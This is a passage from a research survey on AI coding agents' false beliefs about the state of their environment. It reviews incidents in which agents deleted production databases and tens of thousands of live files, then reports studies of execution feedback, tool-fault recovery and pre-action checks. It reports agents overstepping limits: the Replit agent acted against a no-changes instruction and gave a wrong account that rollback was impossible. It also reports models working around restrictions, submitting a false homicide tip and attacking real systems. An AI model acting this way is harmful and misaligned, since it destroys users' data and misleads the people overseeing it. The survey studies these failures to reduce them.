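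Running `terraform state list` first would have shown the production database among the resources to be deleted. `terraform destroy` also normally shows what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline describes an auto-approve command, which skips that confirmation.

Fortune (2026) gives a setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the production system was deleted only because the state file had also been swapped. The agent was right about what `terraform destroy` does but wrong about which state file the command would read, so the error was in $\hat{s}$, not $\hat{T}$. The agent had swapped the file itself, so it also failed to track the consequences of an earlier action, which GlobeBench found hard for most models.

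Grigorev read the agent's reason, found it logical and let the command run. His review did not prevent the error because he shared the agent's false belief.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups. The agent did this with one API call to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

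The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It used an access token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised that the token could delete volumes. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes the mistake as one that should have stayed within staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. But the volume held live customer data, which the agent would have discovered by looking up which environment and services used it. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand, and the data was eventually recovered.

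It is less clear what the agent expected here than in Grigorev's case, where the agent gave its reason before it acted. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own report. The most likely explanation is still that the agent had a false belief about the volume, because deleting live customer data would be a strange way to fix a login problem.

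### Links that looked like folders

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to copy the files of a program that analyses stock-options data, then repair and test the copies without touching the originals. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) gives the most complete figures. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere on the computer. These junctions led to the developer's live files.

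While clearing the old test copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to. It removed about 55,550 files, of which around 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were live. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The agent also destroyed the contents stored in the project's Git repository, which keeps old versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

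SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent mistook the junctions for real folders, which is an error about the state of the file system. The command `dir /AL /S` would have listed the junctions and their targets. That might not have been enough, because the agent also had to know whether its deletion tool would remove only the link or follow it and delete the files in the target folder.

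Although several outlets covered the case, their reports go back to one Reddit post, which no longer exists. They are not independent confirmations.

Three more reports from the summer of 2026 have a similar pattern:

- Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 took a production database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.
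- In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent took a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.
- Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a script that Sebastien Guillemot had requested to clear up temporary files. Claude Fable wrote it and started a safety review, and the harness then switched to the older Opus 4.8, which ran a test that wiped 700 GB, including a week's work. The outlet blames a variable collision, in which one variable name serves two purposes.

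In most of these cases, the agent meant to delete something but was wrong about what it was deleting. Knowing the commands better would have done little to prevent that. Guillemot's loss shows that checks can be risky too, because testing a deletion command is safe only if the command cannot reach real files.

### Replit's impossible rollback

In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building software, deleted Jason Lemkin's production database after he had told it to change nothing without permission. In the agent's later account, reported by Analytics India Magazine, it "panicked" on seeing an empty database and assumed that a push would be safe. A push normally changes a database's structure to match the program's code. The agent's account is the only evidence that it expected the push to be safe.

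The agent's next prediction is better documented. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that a report in the AI Incident Database quotes. Replit's documentation might also have shown the agent's mistake. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options.

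Analytics India Magazine had meanwhile reported that the deletion was irreversible. If Lemkin had also believed this, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

Agents in GlobeBench rarely predicted that an action would fail when it would have worked. But this mistake is harder to correct than wrongly predicting success, because an agent that expects an action to fail has no reason to try it and so never sees the result.

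### Incidents without a wrong prediction

An agent can also do harm when it correctly predicts the effects of its actions but is wrong about what it is allowed to do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting round a token or fee that protected data, and using URL shorteners to evade a tool's limits. The Korean-language summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026) says that Anthropic attributes most of the cases to persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

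The most widely reported case is harder to classify. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and perform tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. This would be a wrong prediction if the model thought the form was a harmless exercise. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". That does not establish what the model expected the form to do, so the case is not evidence of a wrong prediction.

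### The model's error, its access and the backups

A false belief about a folder is a small error, but the size of the resulting loss depended on what the agent had permission to change and whether a copy of the data survived.

| Incident | The agent's error | What let it reach the data | What happened to the backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Took a missing folder for a real one | Ordinary access to the user's files | Attempts to undo the moves failed |
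| DataTalks.Club | Used a state file that listed live systems | Permission to run Terraform; new and old systems in one setup | The snapshots went with the database |
| PocketOS | Probably took live storage for test storage | A token with broad permissions; no confirmation step | They were on the deleted volume |
| Windows junctions | Treated links as folders | Permission to delete outside the test copy | The Git history was among the deleted files |
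| Replit | Assumed a push was safe, by its own account | Access to production during development | Rollback worked |

Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's API let one call erase a volume and its backups without confirmation, and tokens for its command-line tool worked across environments, so a person with the same token could have made the same mistake.

Grigorev said the incident was his own fault. Claude had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps \$5 to \$10 a month. Claude's advice about the risk was better than its later choice of command. Grigorev himself had also wrongly assumed that the snapshots would remain after the database was deleted.

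He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and a nightly job restores one to a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works. He also turned on deletion protection, though he points out that someone can still switch it off from the command line. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

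These measures reduce the loss $L$ in the rule for when to check, but they leave the error rate $p$ unchanged because they do not make the agent's predictions more accurate. They work whether the damage comes from a false belief, a typing mistake or disobedience, so their success would not show which of these caused it.

### What an incident can show

Incidents show that a mechanism exists outside the laboratory and what damage it can do, but not how often it occurs. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, so it has an interest in a high count, but the larger problem is that nobody knows how many agent sessions the cases come from. People seldom post about a deletion that went as planned, or about a wrong belief that led only to one failed command. A higher count next year could mean that agents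 had become more error-prone or that more people were using them.

AI companies hold the records that could be used to calculate an incident rate. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleading rate, because many of those transcripts came from settings in which such an incident could not have happened. Anthropic was also searching for break-ins, not wrong predictions. Calculating a useful rate for destructive commands would require the number that agents issued and the share that hit the wrong target.

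Agents' explanations of their own errors are weak evidence of the cause. After Gupta's files disappeared, Slashdot quotes Gemini as writing that it had "failed you completely and catastrophically" and confessing to "gross incompetence". Crane wrote in his headline that his agent had confessed in writing. A model writes these explanations afterward, from the log and the user's questions, and an angry question makes an apology more likely. An explanation can be right where it repeats facts from the log, such as a failed `mkdir`. But the Replit agent, which was wrong about the rollback, also claimed to have panicked, and no log records an inner state like that.

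Text that the agent wrote before acting is better evidence, because the outcome could not have influenced it. This is largely why Grigorev's case is the strongest of the five. Even so, the belief an agent states may not have caused its action.

All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in cybersecurity exercises. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. To test whether Claude's false belief that it was in a simulation explained the attacks on real systems, Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the false belief was at most part of the cause. The same method could test the explanations for deleted files. Researchers could restart the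 agent from the step before the deletion, add a listing of what the command would remove, and see whether the agent still issues the command.

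## Execution feedback: what running the action adds

An agent that deletes the wrong folder discovers the mistake from the result, after the folder is gone. Running an action is a better check when failure does no lasting harm, as when a coding agent runs tests in an isolated copy of a project. Most coding agents work this way, and researchers have only recently measured how much execution contributes.

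### Editing, running, reading and revising

To fix a bug, a coding agent typically inspects the code, edits it, runs tests, reads the output and revises the edit. Suppose a sales program crashes in any month without sales. The agent expects returning 0 for an empty list to fix this, so it makes the edit and runs the tests. They fail with a new error, because another function divides by the returned value. The agent had not read that function, but the error message includes the line number, so the agent can read that line next.

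Running the code corrected this prediction because a test reached the faulty line and the failure was visible. If no test had covered an empty month, the same mistake would have gone unnoticed. Running the code would not have helped either if the user wanted empty months left out of the report, because the agent would have written a test that expects 0, and the test would have passed. The agents that misunderstood the Matplotlib bug in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study failed in this way.

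### The execution-access experiment

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, first counted how often agents run tests in 7,745 public traces from the SWE-bench leaderboard, covering four harnesses and twelve models. Agents averaged 8.8 test runs per task, ranging from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in one harness to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in another. About 58% of the runs passed, and late runs passed more often than early ones. Feedback may have gradually improved the code, but agents also run early tests to reproduce the bug, and those tests are supposed to fail.

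The team then ran a controlled experiment with three coding agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each attempted the same 200 tasks, 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. They did so under five levels of access, which makes 3,000 attempts:

- no project code, with a prompt that forbade tests and project scripts, and without the packages that the projects need;
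- a budget of one test run;
- a budget of three test runs;
- unlimited runs, with a reminder that each run has a cost;
- unlimited runs, with no reminder.

At every level, the agent could still search and read files and try out small pieces of Python. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent and benchmark | No project code | One run | Three runs | Unlimited, with reminder | Unlimited |
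|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For the two commercial agents, unlimited access raised the success rate by an average of 1.25 percentage points. Treating their 400 pairs of attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of about −2 to +4 points. A large benefit on these tasks is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

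Despite the prompt, Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task. About half of those attempts returned a usable pass or fail, while unlimited access produced about five usable results per task. When Lin and colleagues repeated the Verified tasks with the test commands blocked in the software, Claude Code solved 63%, compared with 67% with unlimited access. Claude Code followed the budgets even less closely. It attempted more than six runs per task with a budget of one, so its results at the middle levels are weak evidence of what an enforced limit would do.

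Without running project code, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half the time. On Verified, it took 573 seconds per task instead of 1,234. Codex saved at most 14% of its tokens and very little time.

More execution feedback can make a weak model perform worse. OpenCode did best when limited to one run. With unlimited runs, test output crowded its short context, and it produced a patch (a set of edits) for only about half the tasks, compared with three quarters with one run.

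### Why running added so little

The agents may have remembered some of the fixes, as the frontier models in OpenAI's audit did. Lin and colleagues checked for this by comparing each agent's patches with and without access. Only 24% of Claude Code's patches and 1% of Codex's were identical, so the agents were not simply reproducing a stored answer. A model could still remember which file to change and roughly how, then write the edit differently each time.

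Familiarity remains a possible explanation, although the team also points out that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's training ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared and that it too did equally well with and without access. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the issues in Verified come from the original SWE-bench of 2023, and their fixes were public even earlier. The model also solves only one task in ten, so it has little chance to show a benefit from access.

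The bugs may also have been easy enough to fix by reading the code. The commercial agents made only one edit in 54% to 66% of cases. On tasks they solved both with and without access, they edited a correct file at least 95% of the time, so they did not need a failing test to find the bug. If easy bugs were the whole explanation, running code should have helped more on harder ones. To check this, the researchers measured difficulty by the number of separate blocks of lines that the official fix changes. On the 62 Verified tasks with one block, Claude Code solved 72.6% without access and 79.0% with it. On the 13 tasks with at least four blocks, it solved six without access and three with it. Thirteen tasks are too few to show that running code harms complex repairs, but there is no sign in them that it helps.

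The most direct evidence is for poorly chosen tests. Claude Code tested after editing on 80 of the tasks it failed at both levels, and on 65 of those (81%) at least one of its own test runs had passed. The same was true for all 52 such Codex tasks. Other runs on the same task may have failed, but the agents often had real output that agreed with a wrong fix. The agent chooses the test using the same understanding of the bug that it used to make the edit, so $d$, the chance that the check catches an error, is low.

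Writing more tests does not obviously solve this. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that, across six models, test writing spanned 43% of the repair process on unsolved issues and 38% on solved ones. The difference may arise because agents write tests for longer on harder issues.

The small average difference combines changes in both directions. Claude Code failed 73 of the 200 tasks when it could not run code. It solved 15 of those when it could, but failed 11 of the 127 it had solved without access. Two attempts under identical conditions would also differ on some tasks, and the study did not repeat attempts, so it is unknown how many of these 26 changes came from running the code.

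### Tasks where running matters more

A different experiment found a larger effect. *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces HERMES, a harness that assigns a language model to each relevant file. The models edit their own files and message each other about changes that affect other files. HERMES then runs the project, and a diagnosis model reads the output and selects the files that need another edit. This can repeat up to three times.

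In one test, the team withheld the output of these runs, so the diagnosis model had to judge the edits by reading them. In another, they kept the first run but allowed no revisions. The table gives scores out of 100 with GPT-5.6 Sol. SWE Refactor Bench has 20 migrations of whole projects to different technologies, and DevOps-Gym covers building, configuring, monitoring and repairing software.

| Benchmark | Complete HERMES | No execution output | No revisions |
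|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 97.0 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| DevOps-Gym | 55.4 | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 51.8 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| SWE Refactor Bench | 31.0 | 21.5 | 18.5 |

Withholding the output lowered scores by 3.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, 8.2 on Terminal-Bench and 9.5 on the migrations. With Claude Sonnet 5 and the small Qwen3-8B, the drop was again smallest on SWE-bench Verified. Revising without output achieved only a quarter to a third of the complete system's gain from revising, so most of the benefit depended on seeing real results.

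The two experiments' results on bug fixing are compatible. A loss of 3.2 points is within the range that Lin and colleagues' results allow, and close to the 4 points that Claude Code lost when they blocked its test commands. HERMES is also designed to use execution output to decide which file to revise, so an ordinary agent might not show the same loss.

The comparison between benchmarks also depends on whether one measures the benefit in percentage points or as the share of failures eliminated. HERMES failed 6.2% of the SWE-bench tasks without execution output and 3.0% with it, so the output eliminated about half of the failures. On Terminal-Bench, it eliminated about 15%. Running the action gained more points on the harder benchmarks partly because there were more failures left to correct.

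Running actions is still likely to matter more for some tasks than for others. It probably adds less in a typical bug fix, where the agent can read the issue and the relevant code, and the project already worked apart from the bug. The outcome of a terminal task often depends on facts not in any source file, such as which package versions the machine has or whether another program is using a port. One failed command often reveals such a fact. In a migration, errors compound across many connected edits, and any one of them can break the build.

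Bogomolov and Zharov found that agents can also seldom judge a program's speed from its code. Yet *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that only 11% of agents' performance fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. The researchers re-ran 30 fixes that developers had accepted into their projects. Of these, 18 improved performance by the study's criterion, while 9 made no significant improvement or made performance worse. Running the tests that came with the fixes would not have distinguished the two groups.

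HERMES also shows that raw output alone is not enough. When Jin and colleagues kept the output but removed the diagnosis model, scores fell further than when they withheld the output, by 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 10.6 on Terminal-Bench. Part of this drop is specific to HERMES, which needs the diagnosis to send each error to the right file, but any agent has to interpret a result before it can benefit from it.

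### Results that agents receive and do not use

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models use what a tool returns. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, the model needs a tool to answer a question about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity or property. The tool returns a value chosen to differ from the one the model is likely to remember, so the answer shows which value the model used. The other 250 questions need no tool. A set of rules and two judge models label each answer by majority vote.

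The table shows how 4 of the 19 models handled the tasks that needed a tool, in percent.

| Model | Used the result correctly | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Added invented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 |

Grok-4.3 had the highest score. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B failed mainly because it didn't call the tool and so had no result to use. Most models rarely ignored a result, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in 38% of the cases where it had called the tool. It also called a tool on 98% of the questions that didn't need one. Calling tools often therefore doesn't show that a model uses the results.

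These tasks take a single call with a clean reply, so the agent should always believe the tool. Real tools sometimes return wrong data, which the agent should not believe. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Tools Fail* with a benchmark called ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks that chain together simulated tools, such as looking up a share price, converting the currency and sending an email. Each task runs once normally and once with each of four faults, which makes 2,000 versions. A fault is either explicit, such as a "404" error, or implicit, such as a well-formed reply with a negative number of items in stock. It is also either transient, so that a second call works, or permanent, so that the agent must find another tool or stop.

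Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks when there were no faults, 49.0% with explicit transient faults, and 5.8% with implicit transient faults, even though repeating the call would have fixed both kinds. The agent could not detect the implicit faults, so it passed the bad value on to the next tool.

A prompt that warned of possible tool failures and described ways to recover helped considerably. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 75.5% of tasks with explicit transient faults, almost as many as without faults, and 27.8% of those with implicit ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on tasks with implicit transient faults rose from 6.8% to 43.3%. The team used the warning only in tasks with a fault, so the results do not show whether warned agents also distrust correct replies.

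Even with the warning, recovery depended mainly on whether the fault was visible. On average across nine models, agents responded correctly to 81% of explicit transient faults and about 28% of implicit ones. For permanent faults, they responded correctly to 38% of explicit faults and about 18% of implicit ones. Overall, agents recovered from implicit faults 37 percentage points less often than from explicit ones.

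Larger models may not quickly become better at recovering from faults. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point gain in success without faults but only a 4.9-point gain in recovery. This is weak evidence of a trend because there are only six models, and they come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

The harness can make a hidden fault visible instead. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested this on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with implicit faults. When a tool's reply breaks a known rule, such as that stock cannot be negative, the harness attaches a note listing the rule and the tools that could help. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), this raised success from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Most tasks still failed, and the method works only for faults covered by a written rule. The wording of an error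 may matter less than its presence. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites a study of agents that write database queries, in which raw error messages worked about as well as more informative feedback.

### Predicting cheaply and running only the survivors

In a bug fix, a test run usually takes seconds or minutes. In machine-learning research, testing one idea can mean training a model for hours, so $c$ in the rule for checking is far higher. A quick prediction can then be useful even if it is often wrong, provided that the agent uses it to decide what to run and relies on real results for the final choice.

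In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such predictions are. They formed 18,438 pairs from 895 machine-learning programs that agents had written for 26 tasks. For each pair, a model read both programs and a description of the data, then predicted which would score higher on the hidden test data. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning was right 61.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing.

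Running the programs was better than predicting their results, but a real result can still be a poor guide to performance on the hidden test. An agent that runs a program gets a validation score, measured on data it has held back. The program with the higher validation score also did better on the hidden test in 72.2% of pairs.

Predictions became less useful as the number of options grew. DeepSeek picked the best of five programs only 31% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Zheng and colleagues therefore used predictions as a filter. Their agent, ForeAgent, writes ten candidate programs, compares them in pairs, accepts only comparisons made with at least 70% confidence, and runs only the top-ranked program. They tested it on five scientific tasks with a 12-hour limit against AIDE, an established agent that runs every program it writes. ForeAgent reached its best performance in a sixth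 of the time, considered 3.2 times as many programs, and beat a 6% higher share of human competitors on average. The test was small, with only three runs per task, so the gain in speed is more convincing than the gain in quality.

Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained MLE-World, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 497,056 programs and their recorded output. The model reads a program and predicts what the terminal will show, including any crash, the training log and the validation score.

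1. The agent writes four candidate programs.
2. MLE-World predicts the output of each one.
3. A selection rule uses the predictions to choose a program, for example the one with the highest predicted score, or to revise or combine the candidates.
4. If MLE-World is not confident, the harness runs the chosen program. If it is confident, the agent continues from the predicted output as though it were real.

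The harness always runs a program whose predicted score would be a new record, because what the agent submits depends only on real scores. This limits the optimizer's curse, since an overrated program gets a real score before the agent can submit it. The harness never runs a program whose predicted runtime exceeds the time limit.

A judge found that MLE-World's predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs from the 17 tasks in its training data, compared with 41.1% for the best larger model without this training. MLE-World predicted all the syntax errors, which are visible in the code, and was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time. On three tasks it had not seen, its accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for the larger model.

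Ko and colleagues tested five selection rules within AIDE, with three runs per task and a 12-hour limit. The table gives the range across the five rules. The percentile shows where the agent would have placed among human competitors.

| Version | Mean percentile | Hours of real execution |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE alone | 45.4 | 9.9 |
| With predictions, always running the chosen program | 47.1–52.1 | 7.8–8.9 |
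| With predictions, running it only when needed | 48.3–55.4 | 4.8–6.2 |

Skipping runs when the prediction was confident saved 30% to 40% of the execution time, and no rule clearly lowered the scores. The evidence that predictions improved the results is weaker. When the harness always ran the chosen program, only one rule's gain over AIDE was more than twice its standard error. In a separate test from 150 identical starting points, all three rules tried did better with the predicted output than with the code alone. The predicted output raised the mean percentile from 14.0 to 20.6 for the rule that combines candidates into a new program. This is evidence that the predictions themselves helped, not just the extra candidates.

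The savings don't account for the half-million earlier runs used to train the predictor. MLE-World makes the most sense for a team that already has records of such runs and will keep working on similar tasks.

A general model can also use past results without any training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which took 171,862 GPU-hours. Claude Opus 5 read a description of a proposed change, such as a different optimizer, and predicted how much it would improve the result. The rank correlation between predicted and real improvements averaged 0.51 across five research settings. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the prompt also contained records of earlier experiments in the same setting. In a separate comparison, records from other settings raised the correlation from 0.63 to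 0.73.

The team then had the model choose 3 of 16 proposed experiments to run. They measured regret, the improvement lost by not choosing the best of the 16. Records from the same setting cut average regret by 58%, and records from other settings cut it by 52%. In a longer search limited to 24 experiments, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger with records from the same setting and 11.6% larger with records from other settings.

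More reasoning helped much less than records of earlier runs. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. Reasoning helps more when a model predicts what a program will print, because the code and input determine the output. The effect of a new optimizer depends on facts that are not in the proposal, some of which can be found in the records of earlier runs.

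## Verification steps before and after an action

Learning from errors works well when the errors do no lasting harm. If errors could cause lasting harm, or if each failed attempt is slow, developers can add a separate check before the action, after it, or both. The table shows how four kinds of check apply to the file task, where `archive` is an old file that the agent mistakes for a folder.

| When | Who or what checks | Applied to `mv january.csv archive` |
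|---|---|---|
| Before | A program tests the preconditions | It tests whether `archive` is a folder. |
| Before | A copy of the environment runs the action | The harness runs the command in a copy of the directory and lists the result. |
| Before | Another model judges the action | It reads the command and the earlier output, then approves or objects. |
| After | A program compares the real state with the intended one | It tests whether `archive/january.csv` exists and every other file is unchanged. |

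### StateMirror: testing the assumptions in a command

Shan and colleagues built StateMirror to catch the kind of mistaken call they had counted in coding logs. It runs inside the harness and processes each command in four stages.

1. It converts the command to a standard form. If the command runs a Python script, StateMirror reads the script too.
2. It extracts the facts that the command takes for granted, such as that a file exists. It skips any fact that it cannot work out from the text.
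3. It tests each fact against the real files, installed packages and tool definitions, using operations that only read. If a test is inconclusive, it lets the fact pass.
4. It returns a warning that names each false assumption.

Suppose an agent writes a script containing the line `from dvc import DVC`, which assumes that Python can import a package called `dvc` and that the package provides something called `DVC`. StateMirror finds the package but no `DVC` in `dvc/__init__.py`, the file that sets out what the package provides. Running the script would have caused an import error. StateMirror warns the agent that the package is there but the name is wrong, so the agent should look up the right name instead of trying to install anything.

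The lookup is what separates this from Chen and Chen's precondition check, in which the model stated the preconditions itself and chose no better.

StateMirror checked 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. Human annotators had found a false assumption in 1,401 of them. StateMirror flagged 1,075 actions and was right about 1,011, for a precision of 0.940, a recall of 0.722 and an F1 score of 0.817. The best of three language models scored an F1 of 0.604 on the same task. The models worked from a condensed description of the project, so they often had to guess at facts that StateMirror looked up. They also took about 15 to 18 seconds per action, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror.

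More than half of these actions were faulty. Faults are much rarer in normal work, so false alarms could make up a larger share of the warnings there. They did not in a live run on 385 tasks, where the command failed after 46 of StateMirror's 50 warnings.

Most of the 390 mistakes the checker missed came from assumptions it never extracted, for example because they were hidden in a command's options. It also misses facts that exist only while a program runs. More fundamentally, it tests whether a command can run, not what the command will do. It would probably let `mv january.csv archive` through even if `archive` were not a directory, because `january.csv` exists and `mv` accepts an ordinary file as its destination. Checking adds almost no overhead per action, but someone has to write the extraction rules for each language and tool, and the tested version covers Python projects.

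### Why fewer errors did not mean more solved tasks

Shan and colleagues then let StateMirror block faulty commands. It blocks a command only if the command can't work when the assumption is false, for example because it has to read a file that is missing. They took the 79 runs with Qwen3.8-27B in which StateMirror had found such a fault, replayed each one up to that command, and let the agent continue with blocking turned on. Average time fell by 15.8%, from 739 to 623 seconds, and tokens fell by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks both with and without blocking.

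These savings apply only to the 79 of 475 runs that had a fault. If the other runs took about as long, the time saved across all 475 would be less than 3%.

The number of solved tasks probably stayed the same because the agent gets much the same information without StateMirror. It runs the faulty import, reads the error and looks up the right name. The warning saves those steps, but saving them rarely affects whether the agent fixes the bug. An agent that has misunderstood the bug will still write the wrong fix, though with fewer failed commands. Seventy-nine tasks are too few to rule out a small gain, for instance among agents that would otherwise run out of steps.

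In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different check. One model wrote a plan, and a second checked that the tools existed, the arguments fitted and the preconditions held. The first model revised the plan until it passed. The table compares this method with an agent that followed an unchecked plan. Both methods used GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from each of two tool-use benchmarks.

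| Benchmark | Measure | Unchecked plan | Checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Runs with no invalid call | 47% | 94% |
| | Tasks completed | 94% | 94% |
| ToolSandbox | Runs with no invalid call | 48% | 94% |
| | Tasks completed | 69% | 63% |

The drop on ToolSandbox is within the margin of error. On BFCL, 106 of the unchecked runs contained an invalid call, and 88% of those still succeeded because the agent read the error and recovered. When Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, used an unchecked plan, 93% of its successes came after an invalid call.

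In the rule for when to check, $L$ is small for a call that the environment rejects, so a check is worthwhile only if it uses very few tokens and little time. StateMirror meets that condition, but a model that reads plans may not. On τ³-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service, one version of the plan check added 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds per task and did not measurably reduce invalid calls. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that the customer's replies made the plans out of date. A plan check cannot catch a precondition that becomes false after the check.

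### SimAct: trying plans in a forecast copy

Running an action in a copy of the environment can reveal a wrong effect as well as a false precondition. For example, if `archive is an existing file rather than a directory, running `mv january.csv archive` in a copy of the directory would show that the command overwrites it. This method is limited to environments that can be copied. A copy of a terminal can be nearly exact, but future conditions such as tomorrow's traffic can't be copied.

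Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DynaDrive-Bench*, tested agents that plan a driver's errands in a simulated city. The agent decides when to leave, which route to take, and where to park and refuel. The cost $G$ of a day combines travel time, waiting, lateness and money. The score compares it with $G^*$, the cost of a reference plan made with full knowledge of that day:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times 2^{-\max(0,\; G/G^* - 1)/0.1}$$

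The score halves for every 10% that a day costs above the reference, so a day that costs 20% more scores 25. A day scores 0 if an errand is left undone, someone doesn't get home, or the car doesn't have enough energy for the next day's commute.

The team's method, SimAct, gives the agent a tool called `simulate_plans`, which accepts up to four complete plans. The simulator copies the current state into a forecast of the city, with typical traffic and any incidents the agent already knows about, then runs each plan to the end of the day. It reports lateness, waiting, spending and remaining energy, and recommends the cheapest plan that completes the day. The agent may choose another plan, but it must simulate before its first action and again whenever events differ from the plan.

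Across eight agents and 144 days, SimAct raised the mean score from 34.6 to 48.2, closing about 21% of the gap to the reference. Claude Opus 5.5 gained the most, rising from 38.3 to 62.5 and closing about 39% of its gap. Across all agents, the number of days that failed only because the car lacked energy for the next morning fell from 94 to 17.

For two of the agents, the team also tested versions without parts of the method.

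| Version | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 29.6 | 27.5 |
| The agent writes its own forecast of each plan | 24.1 | 34.0 |
| Simulator, no recommendation | 32.2 | 41.2 |
| Full SimAct | 37.5 | 44.3 |
| SimAct, ranking plans without the scoring formula | 30.3 | 39.8 |

Both agents did better with simulated results than with their own predictions, and DeepSeek scored lower with its own predictions than with no lookahead. Part of SimAct's gain, though, comes from the simulator ranking plans by the benchmark's scoring formula, whose weights the agents were not told. When the simulator instead ranked plans by completion, lateness and the user's stated priorities, DeepSeek lost almost all of its gain. Across the three agents tested this way, a little over half of the gain remained.

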